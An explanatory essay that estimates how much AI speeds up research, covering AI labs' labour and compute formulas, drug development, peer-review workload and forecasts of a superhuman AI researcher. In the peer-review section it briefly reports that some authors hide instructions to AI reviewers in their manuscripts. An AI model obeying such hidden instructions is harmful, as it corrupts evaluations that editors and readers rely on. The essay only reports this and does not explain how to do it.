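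Adjusting for verbose or low-value code lowers the estimate. In METR's first developer trial, people who could use AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines, though with a wide margin of error. Dividing 8 by 1.8 and taking the square root gives a labour speedup of 2.1. One colleague suggested that AI might be 1.5 times as verbose and that half of the remaining code might have very little value, which would reduce the speedup to 1.6. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. He notes that this assumes AI helps only with code, so the true figure could be higher.

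Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* in response to the system card for Mythos Preview. In the system card, Anthropic mentioned a fourfold productivity gain but said that the speedup in its overall progress was still well short of twofold. Redwood's best guess at the time was that labour had sped up by only 1.55 times, and it complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about the survey, not even the question.

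Employees could honestly answer "four" even if Redwood was right. Suppose an AI researcher used to run two experiments a week and now runs eight. Without AI, this week's work would take her four times as long. But she used to run only the two most promising experiments, and the six she has added are probably less valuable, so AI might help her no more than working 1.5 times faster at everything would.

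Even a true labour speedup of four would not make Anthropic's models improve four times faster, because researchers also need computing power. If they have ideas four times as fast but the company has the same number of chips, the ideas wait in a queue. Redwood estimates that with computing power for experiments held constant:

**speedup in AI research = (labour speedup)^0.55**

By this formula, a labour speedup of 4 makes research about 2.1 times faster. Redwood then attributes roughly two thirds of AI progress to research and one third to larger training runs, which do not grow any faster because researchers do. That gives:

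**speedup in progress = 2/3 × speedup in AI research + 1/3**

The result is about 1.75. Applied to the other estimates, the two formulas give:

| Labour speedup | Source of the estimate | AI research | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Redwood's guess for spring 2026 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.8 | Kwa, from eight times the code | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff, March 2026 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 5.3 | Needed for twice the progress | 2.5 | 2.0 |
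| 12 | Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

An eightfold rise in code is thus compatible with progress only 1.5 times as fast. But the exponent is uncertain. Redwood considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, so a fourfold labour speedup could make progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

Anthropic expected a much weaker link between labour and progress than Redwood did. It estimated in its system card that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the fourfold gain it had observed in its survey. If "productivity" meant a labour speedup, that would be a speedup of about 40 times, which Redwood thought would far more than double progress. Anthropic may instead have meant that its survey answers do not correspond to any exact quantity, in which case the fourfold figure carries little information.

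Cotra works in the other direction, starting from METR's doubling and estimating the labour speedup that would explain it. Computing power did not grow faster, so software progress must have sped up by a factor of more than two, perhaps two to three. If labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, the labour speedup must be the square of that, or four to nine times. She then raises the estimate to about 10 times, because faster research uses up the easier improvements sooner, leaving ones that take more work. Redwood's formula leaves out this effect, which is one reason it gives a lower figure of 5.3 for the required labour speedup.

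Cotra's figure is close to the 12 from the Slack polls, so the employees' estimates and METR's doubling could both be roughly right. But the match only weakly supports either, since Cotra chose plausible values for several unknowns and the polls were informal. If 12 was too high, AI may have caused less of the acceleration than METR thought, or labour may matter more than Cotra assumed.

By the same arithmetic, even these companies are far from a tenfold speedup. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, Redwood's formulas imply that labour would have to become about 130 times faster for progress to go ten times faster. Redwood intended the formulas only for increases of less than about 30 times, so the exact number is unreliable. But if labour becomes that fast, the supply of chips for experiments will probably limit progress far more than it does now.

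## From saved hours to finished discoveries

At an AI company, a shortage of chips can cancel out much of what researchers gain by working faster. Scientists elsewhere wait for experiments, for patients to respond to treatment and for other people to check their results. The time they save on a task speeds up a discovery only if the project also gets through those steps sooner.

### Anthropic's acceleration scenarios

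In its November 2026 report on how scientists use Claude, Anthropic modelled how much more research each field could produce with AI. It presented the results as scenarios based on its assumptions, not as forecasts.

The model builds on SciNet's catalogue of 7,262 research tasks, which contains 90,583 smaller steps according to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*. A language model compared pairs of tasks and judged which one AI could do better, which gave each task a rating similar to a chess rating. Drawing charts and running statistical tests rated high, while purifying mixtures in a laboratory rated low. Scientists' use of Claude fits these ratings, since the top fifth of tasks had a share of Claude sessions two to four times their share of research time.

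The ratings only put tasks in order, so Anthropic also had to convert them into hours. *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes the method. Anthropic defined five levels of AI involvement, from none to full automation, counted them as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the labour, and then matched them to tasks by rating. If everyone used current AI to the full, it would take over between 27% and 52% of the researcher hours in a new study, with a median of 38%.

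As a quick check, the bottleneck formula gives an overall speedup of 1/(1 − 0.38), or about 1.6 times, if AI did 38% of the work instantly. The ends of the range give 1.4 and 2.1. Anthropic's results for individual fields run from 1.35 for the arts to 2.02 for statistics, so this scenario differs little from the simple formula.

SciNet estimates that research takes up 36.6% of scientists' working time, so the 38% saving comes to about five and a half hours in a 40-hour week. Google's respondents already report saving nearly seven hours, though these may not all be research hours. The headline in 新智元, which equates the 38% with a three-day working week, would be right only if scientists did nothing but research.

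Anthropic's other two scenarios assume more capable AI:

| Scenario | Statistics | Computer science | Laboratory sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current abilities, used by everyone | 2.02 | 1.96 | 1.41 (chemistry) |
| AI does 75% of non-physical work | About 7 | Nearly 8 | 2 to 3 |
| AI does all non-physical work | 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 | 3 to 4 |

The ceiling of 16 is based on Anthropic's assumptions that a researcher costs $95 an hour, an AI agent costs $30 an hour, and the agent needs 0.2 hours to replace one human hour. The agent would therefore do an hour of human work for $6 instead of $95, so the same budget would buy about 16 times as much work. If AI cost half as much, the ceiling would be about 32.

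The figures for laboratory sciences are higher than the bottleneck formula allows. Physical work takes up about 40% of researchers' time in these fields, which limits the speedup to 2.5, or about 2.3 after paying for the AI. A result of three or four is possible only if extra thinking can replace some of the physical work, for example if a chemist runs more simulations and makes fewer compounds. Economists describe this with a number σ, which is 0 if a project always needs the same mix of work and rises as one kind more easily replaces another. If physical work is a share *w* of the cost and AI cuts the cost of everything else to a fraction *c*, then:

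**output for the same budget = (*w* + (1 − *w*) · *c*^(1 − σ))^(−1/(1 − σ))**

With *w* = 0.4 and *c* = 6/95, output rises 2.3-fold when σ is 0 and 3.3-fold when σ is 0.5. Anthropic may have used a different formula, but its result must depend on a similar assumption about substitution. The middle scenario seems to depend on it even more, because if tasks had to be done in fixed proportions, automating 75% of the work could raise output at most fourfold.

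Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that the model doesn't fully count equipment and materials, or the quality of the hypotheses. Suppose a chemistry laboratory spends a third of its budget on equipment and materials and needs the same amount for every project. The 1.41-fold gain on the other two thirds becomes about 1.24-fold overall.

All of these figures measure output per dollar. With a gain of 1.41, a chemistry department could finish 141 projects for the money it now spends on 100, but each project could still take as long as before.

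### From drug target to approved drug

Drug developers know how long their slow steps take, so it is easier to trace a gain at one step through to a finished drug. In *How to improve R&D productivity*, Paul and colleagues (2010) estimated the duration and success rate of each stage for large drug companies. Their total of 13.5 years still falls within the 10 to 15 years people in the industry usually quote.

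| Stage | Years | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| From target to clinical candidate | 4.5 | 51% |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1 | 69% |
| Phase 1 trials, mainly of safety | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase 2 trials, the first real test of whether the drug works | 2.5 | 34% |
| Phase 3 trials, in many more patients | 2.5 | 70% |
| Regulatory review | 1.5 | 91% |

Insilico Medicine, which uses generative AI to design drugs, reports that its programmes from 2021 to 2024 usually took 12 to 18 months to choose a clinical candidate, the compound a company prepares for human trials. It puts the figure for conventional programmes at 2.5 to 4 years, which makes the task speedup roughly 1.7 to 4 times. The company made this comparison itself and did not match programmes by difficulty, although it is easier to find a compound for a well-studied target than for a new one.

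The two stages before human trials take 5.5 years in the table. Halving them would shorten the timeline from 13.5 years to 10.75, a research speedup of 1.26. If AI did all the preclinical work instantly, the remaining eight years would limit the speedup to 1.7.

AI could help more by improving the odds of success than by saving time. At the rates in the table, only about 12% of the drugs that enter trials reach the market. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted the AI-derived drugs that had completed each phase by the end of 2023. They found that 21 of 24 had succeeded in phase 1, but only 4 of 10 in phase 2. With so few drugs, the true success rate in phase 2 could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

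If those rates held and the later stages stayed the same, about 22% of AI-derived candidates would reach the market. A company would get nearly twice as many drugs from the same number of candidates, although none would arrive sooner. Most of that gain comes from the phase 1 success rate, which may be too high because the sample included existing drugs that AI had matched to new diseases. The phase 2 rate, which matters more, is close to the historical average. So far, these data suggest that AI helps chemists design safer molecules, but they do not show that it picks better biological targets.

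Rentosertib is one of the best-known tests of both, because Insilico used AI to choose the target as well as the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Insilico took about 18 months to go from choosing the target to naming the candidate in early 2021. The phase 2a results appeared in June 2025, more than four years later.

In that trial, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave 71 patients in China one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks (*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*). They mainly tested safety, and the rate of side effects was broadly similar across the groups. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 with the placebo. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a range for the difference, from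 11 millilitres in the placebo's favour to 248 in the drug's. The result is encouraging, but a larger and longer trial would have to confirm it. The decisive trials of nintedanib, an approved drug for the same disease, treated each patient for 52 weeks.

Anthropic acknowledges this limit. Its *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude designed protein binders at least as well as leading human experts, but adds that many aspects of speeding up drug development from end to end depend more on policy and operations than on scientific capability.

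### Who checks the extra work

Scientists also have to wait for colleagues to check their papers, and AI has made it easier to write papers than to review them. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and records, describes trustworthy evaluation as the main constraint on the whole system.

The growth in submissions is clearest at individual venues. The journal *Organization Science* received 42% more manuscripts after ChatGPT's release, and many of the additional ones showed strong signs of AI writing. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, grew by 25% a year before ChatGPT and by 59% a year afterwards. Other causes, such as the general boom in AI research, surely account for some of that growth.

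Some of the additional papers add little. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis that found that 411 of 3,465 papers based on a large American health survey, or 12%, effectively repeated others. They also describe an automated system that wrote 166 complete machine-learning papers. Reviewers scored 140 of these, and only 11.4% averaged at least six on a scale like ICLR's, so people still have to spend time reading papers that turn out to be weak.

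Wu (2026) reports in *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* that joining a computer architecture conference committee means reviewing about 15 papers at roughly a day each, and that submissions have been growing by 30% to 50% a year. If the number of reviewers stayed the same, 15 days of work would become 20 to 22 after one year. These figures are a researcher's impressions, but other conferences have grown faster. Submissions to ICML, a machine-learning conference, more than doubled between 2025 and 2026.

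Conferences have responded by testing AI reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, with free access to OpenAI's models provided by the company. All 22,977 papers that entered full review received a clearly labelled AI review. Surveyed authors, reviewers and organisers often preferred the AI reviews to human ones for technical accuracy and research suggestions. But the AI misread some equations and tables, had trouble separating serious problems from trivial ones, and wrote more than readers wanted.

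The pilot did not replace any human reviewer, and the AI gave no scores or recommendations, so committee members had more to read. If one person spent ten minutes on each AI review, the reading would take more than 3,800 hours in total. If an AI review could safely replace one human review of each paper, the saving would be much larger, about 90 working years at a single conference, assuming each human review takes a day.

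Other pilots have improved reviews or papers without clearly reducing the work. At ICLR 2025, organisers ran a randomised trial in which an AI suggested improvements to reviewers' reports. Reviewers revised 5,031 of the 18,946 reports that received suggestions, and the revised reports were clearer and more informative. Revising is extra work for reviewers, although a clearer report may save authors time.

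In 2026, ICML and STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, offered authors feedback from a Google tool. According to Wu, 92.1% of participants found it helpful, and 35.4% of theory authors found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Reviewers may also benefit, because they see fewer papers with errors that the authors could have caught. But authors may also use the feedback to make weak papers look stronger. Wang and colleagues describe experiments in which changes to presentation alone altered AI reviewers' judgements. Some authors have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts.

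None of these pilots has shown that AI reduces reviewers' overall workload. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), an October proposal for further trials, lists the workload of reviewers and conference chairs among the things that still need evaluation.

Checking also takes time long before a paper reaches a journal. Liao and colleagues found that scientists followed up on ChatGPT's answers more often when a request needed greater expertise, so the checking tends to fall on people whose time is scarce. Anthropic's own staff face the same difficulty. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, the company's AI agents were working about six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their week to read everything their agents produced. Many build tools to monitor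 the agents instead, so nobody looks at some of the output.

### Can the slow steps shrink too?

All of these calculations assume that the slow steps stay as slow as they are now. People who expect a large acceleration reply that once thinking takes little effort, scientists will do more of it to find ways to avoid, automate or speed up those steps. The backlog of untested hypotheses that Codreanu and colleagues report could be temporary if laboratories invest in clearing it.

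The best evidence for this reply comes from cases where AI helps scientists choose better experiments. Protein designers used to test thousands of candidates to find one that bound its target. Now they often need to test only a few dozen, so AI has reduced the amount of laboratory work without making any single test faster. The phase 1 results for AI-derived drugs could be another example, since each failure avoided in phase 1 frees money and patients for a different drug.

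The evidence for simulation and automation is weaker. AlphaFold gave biologists millions of predicted structures, but laboratories kept depositing experimental ones at about the same rate. Automated laboratories have reduced the number of experiments needed for some problems in chemistry and materials science, but they cannot yet do most work with animals or patients.

Checking has become much faster in one field, mathematics. Michael Rubinstein and the maintainers of Lean checked Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis within about a day of its release in November 2026, though the code ran to about 17 million lines. No program like Lean can confirm that a drug works or that a historian has read a document correctly.

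Scientists are also using AI for parts of research they used to keep for themselves. Ideas and hypotheses make up about 8% of sessions with Claude Science, according to 新智元, roughly the same as their share of research time and about twice their share in ordinary Claude. In biology and biomedicine, Claude worked highly autonomously in 73.3% of Claude Science sessions, compared with 23.7% in ordinary Claude. These figures show that scientists now hand over longer and harder work, but they don't measure how many of the resulting ideas were good. People who chose a specialised research tool may also have started with more ambitious requests.

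Some slow steps can shrink without AI. The first COVID-19 vaccine to complete a large trial won emergency authorisation in Britain less than 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Governments paid for factories before the results were in, companies overlapped trial phases they normally run in sequence, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived. Developers also built on years of earlier vaccine research, and the virus was spreading so quickly that a trial with tens of thousands of volunteers produced an answer within months.

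Few diseases offer those conditions. A tenfold speedup would take a drug from target to approval in about 16 months. For pulmonary fibrosis, a single trial with 52 weeks of treatment would leave four months for everything else, including recruiting patients. Developers could shorten the trial if an early measurement, such as a blood test, reliably predicted patients' health a year later. AI might help them find such a measurement, but they would first have to follow patients for the full year to show that it works.

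## Do the measurements point to an approaching acceleration?

Outside mathematics, most measured speedups are far below tenfold. A small speedup could still grow into a large one if each new generation of tools adds to it. In November 2026 several forecasters argued that this is already happening in AI research, while others expected slower and less even effects.

### One gain or a new gain every year

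Suppose scientists work 1.2 times as fast with AI, roughly what Google's respondents reported. They may get that gain only once, if later versions help with little beyond drafts and code. Or each year's tools may make them another 1.2 times as fast.

| | Gain reached once | Gain repeated every year |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup in year 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Year 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Year 5 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Year 10 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
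| Work done in ten years, at the old pace | 12 years' worth | 31 years' worth |

The two cases are identical in the first year, and in the second they differ by too little for most surveys to detect. By the tenth year they differ about fivefold. The repeated gain would not reach the tenfold benchmark until its thirteenth year, while a 1.5-fold gain each year would pass it in the sixth.

The bottleneck formula still applies as the speedup from AI grows. If AI makes half of a project 6.2 times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.7 times as fast.

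To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to time similar people on similar work with successive generations of tools. METR came close with its two trials, but only ten developers took part in both.

A sudden jump can also have a one-time cause. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, from spring 2026, Todd considered why Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's capability index. He thought the most likely explanations were chance, including Anthropic catching up from a weak position, and an unusually large training run that the company couldn't keep repeating. By November, according to Mowshowitz, Todd was projecting from Anthropic's data that Claude would be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027.

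### Old tools in new studies

Published studies usually describe tools that scientists have already replaced. Researchers must recruit participants, run the study, analyse the results and get through peer review, while AI companies release new models every few months. The results of the 2024 trial with 288 researchers, for example, appeared only in June 2026. If the true speedup grew by 20% a year, a two-year-old figure would be too low by a factor of 1.44.

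Forecasts go out of date too. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast was that by the end of the year, the best AI model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The best model at the time could do tasks of about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for a newer model, and by early March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her software forecasts much too conservative. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that such abilities are getting harder to measure.

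The length of a research project further delays any measurement of how much AI sped it up. If the wheat biologist started a two-year project with the agents of 2026, nobody could measure how much time the agents saved until about 2028. The lag is therefore a reason to expect later figures to be higher, but we can't infer from it how much higher.

### The argument that progress will feed on itself

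Cotra starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled. She thinks such a doubling requires its researchers to work about ten times as fast, as if they were in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. That would be a bigger speedup than giving each researcher nine assistants, because ten people rarely get ten times as much valuable work done as one.

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, with faster researchers building better models that speed the researchers up further, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

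The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, drew a similar conclusion in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group takes METR's doubling and METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, and infers that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. (The figure matches 2^0.8, or 80% of a doubling if the causes multiply.) In the scenario, AI does not speed up progress that much until five months later.

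The group then forecast when a company would have a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI so good that the company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The methods gave different dates:

| What the group extrapolated | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Its own model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
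| The growth in speedup per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Speedups that staff reported for themselves | Mid-2028 |

All six contributors now think this AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

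The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use data from one company, Anthropic. The February date is also fragile. In the group's August forecasts, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November. Keeping only the simulations that match this speedup therefore leaves fewer than 40 in every 1,000, and those may match for the wrong reasons. When the group also required the simulations to show a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the forecast date moved later.

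In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change in August. The large November update came mainly from METR's assessment, so an error in that assessment would affect the forecast.

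In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts much of the argument but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little under 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Whether the loop is strong enough

AI's contributions to AI research are not guaranteed to compound, because later improvements are usually harder to find. Suppose each generation of AI doubles the research effort, and the first generation takes a year to build. If each new generation needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third takes less than seven. If each needs three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows even though AI is doing a growing share of the research.

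Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links. More capable AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence for the link from capability to labour, but much weaker evidence that labour alone can keep raising total effort. Experiments also need chips, and a shortage of them could cap progress at several times today's pace. He concludes that it "could still go either way".

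Some economists hold a stricter view of this bottleneck. Davidson wrote on November 12 that the doubling ruled out strong versions of this view that he had seen economists endorse. Six days later he wrote only that it counted against the most extreme version, in which extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because METR could rule out faster growth only in the computing power used for training.

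Karthik Tadepalli makes that gap central to his reply. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more chips for experiments. In the model from Redwood Research that he uses:

**speedup in AI research = (labour speedup)^0.55 × (increase in experimental computing)^0.45**

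Doubling experimental computing relative to the old trend, with no gain in labour, makes AI research 1.37 times as fast and overall progress 1.24 times as fast. If labour and experimental computing both rose 2.5-fold, overall progress would double. The labour increase alone would make progress only 1.44 times as fast, and doubling progress through labour alone would take a 5.3-fold rise. A later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

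Tadepalli infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives, not from its records. A defender of METR's estimate could also argue that Anthropic would have bought or moved those chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, which would make AI the indirect cause. Whether the gain came directly from AI or through extra chips still matters for a forecast, because a company can move chips from other work to experiments only until it runs out, so that part of the gain may happen only once.

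He also doubts that AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers as much as they say. By the same formula, even a sevenfold labour speedup would mean the company should prefer losing 91% of its experimental computing to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers to make a similar choice, the median answer was to give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, which implies a labour speedup of about 1.3. That figure comes from a different company, and it leaves out any gain researchers already had from GPT-5.2, the older model used for comparison. Still, people may answer more carefully when asked what they would give up than when asked to estimate a speedup.

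Tadepalli's remaining evidence is that Google DeepMind's new Gemini models have caught up in public tests. If faster internal research determined which company led, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. Google DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models, which outsiders can't compare.

### From faster AI research to faster science

Even if AI research accelerates, three more things have to happen before a chemist or a biologist notices a difference in their own work. AI that excels at AI research has to become, or build, AI that excels at other sciences. That AI has to do most of the thinking in those sciences, and scientists have to shorten the experiments and trials that remain.

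The AI Futures Project expects AI to move quickly from AI research to other expert work. Tadepalli objects that METR's assessment contains no evidence on this. Training data may be plentiful for coding but scarce for a skill such as judging whether a cell culture looks healthy, and a smarter model might not speed up the collection of more data. He finds such a bottleneck plausible but has not settled on a view.

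Physical work limits the last step. Even an AI better than every expert would not produce a century of progress in biology in a decade unless it also reduced the need for experiments or found ways to run many more at once.

In economic reasoning about bottlenecks, gains can be very large in some areas and small in others, as in Anthropic's scenarios for different fields. Economists have already seen some of this unevenness with AlphaFold, which changed basic research more clearly than drug research.

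### The case for slower effects

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. Kapoor and Narayanan made this argument earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, in which "normal" includes even technologies as important as electricity and the internet.

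Their example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to protect patients. They go on to ask whether computer simulation could replace some tests, or whether regulators could work differently. They argue that AI executives who predict a compressed century often ignore such obstacles. That criticism is only partly fair to Amodei, who has said he expects some experiments to remain slow.

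They also point to what they call a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended tasks. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use easily checked tasks. When Kapoor and colleagues had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. If this weakness persists, a company could automate nearly all its coding and still depend on people to choose what to study. The group plans to repeat the test with newer models because this result will also go out of date.

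Kapoor and Narayanan have also argued that AI could slow science down by helping researchers produce more without understanding more. A field can lose time if scientists have to read many thin papers to find the useful ones, build on results that nobody has checked properly, or crowd into the topics where AI works best. Publication records give mixed evidence on these risks, and no study has shown that a whole field has slowed down.

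### The evidence each side finds hardest to explain

Mathematics is evidence against the view that AI's effects will be slow. Thirty-two of the 100 most-discussed open problems were solved in six months, mostly by AI, when universities and journals had barely begun to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues could reply that proofs are among the easiest results in science to check. That explains why mathematics came first, but settling a famous conjecture also takes long exploration without a clear signal of progress, which many people would have called open-ended work. Their argument about understanding holds up better, because mathematicians have yet to absorb many of the new proofs.

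The case for acceleration is harder to reconcile with the evidence from laboratory scientists. As late as September 2026, scientists in Google's survey reported saving only about seven hours a week, and outdated tools cannot explain much of why the saving was so small. Cotra's side can reply that AI companies have concentrated on their own research and use stronger models than the public can get. If so, large gains for other scientists would come only after AI research had accelerated, and the saving in 2026 should be modest. The reply is consistent, but it also means that current surveys provide no evidence for the final steps of the forecast.

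### What would tell them apart in 2027 and 2028

| Observation | If gains keep growing and spread | If gains level off or stay uneven |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace, measured again in late 2027 | Well above twice the old pace | About twice, or lower |
| A superhuman AI researcher | By mid-2028 | Not by the end of 2028 |
| Agents' papers on open-ended questions | Expert reviewers regularly accept them | Reviewers still reject most |
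| Time laboratory scientists save | Rises clearly each year | Stays near seven hours a week |
| Preprints in experimental fields | Growth catches up with theory | Theory keeps growing faster |
| Clinical trials | New methods begin to shorten them | Similar length, with more candidates waiting |

The rows about AI research mainly test whether the gains from using AI to speed up AI research compound. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would be strong evidence against Tadepalli's view, but Kapoor and colleagues could still be right about medicine if trials took as long as before. Reliable AI outside research might also change minds. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra asked Narayanan about an agent that could plan a wedding reliably but was too slow and expensive to sell. He said it would be "super convincing", because he did not expect cost to remain a barrier for long.

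If governments or companies deliberately slowed development, a missed forecast date would be harder to interpret, because the AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no such slowdown. Drug approvals will not show by 2028 whether an acceleration has begun, because at the usual pace a compound that enters human trials in 2027 would reach patients around 2035. The earliest signs in medicine would be shorter trials or fewer failures in phase 2.
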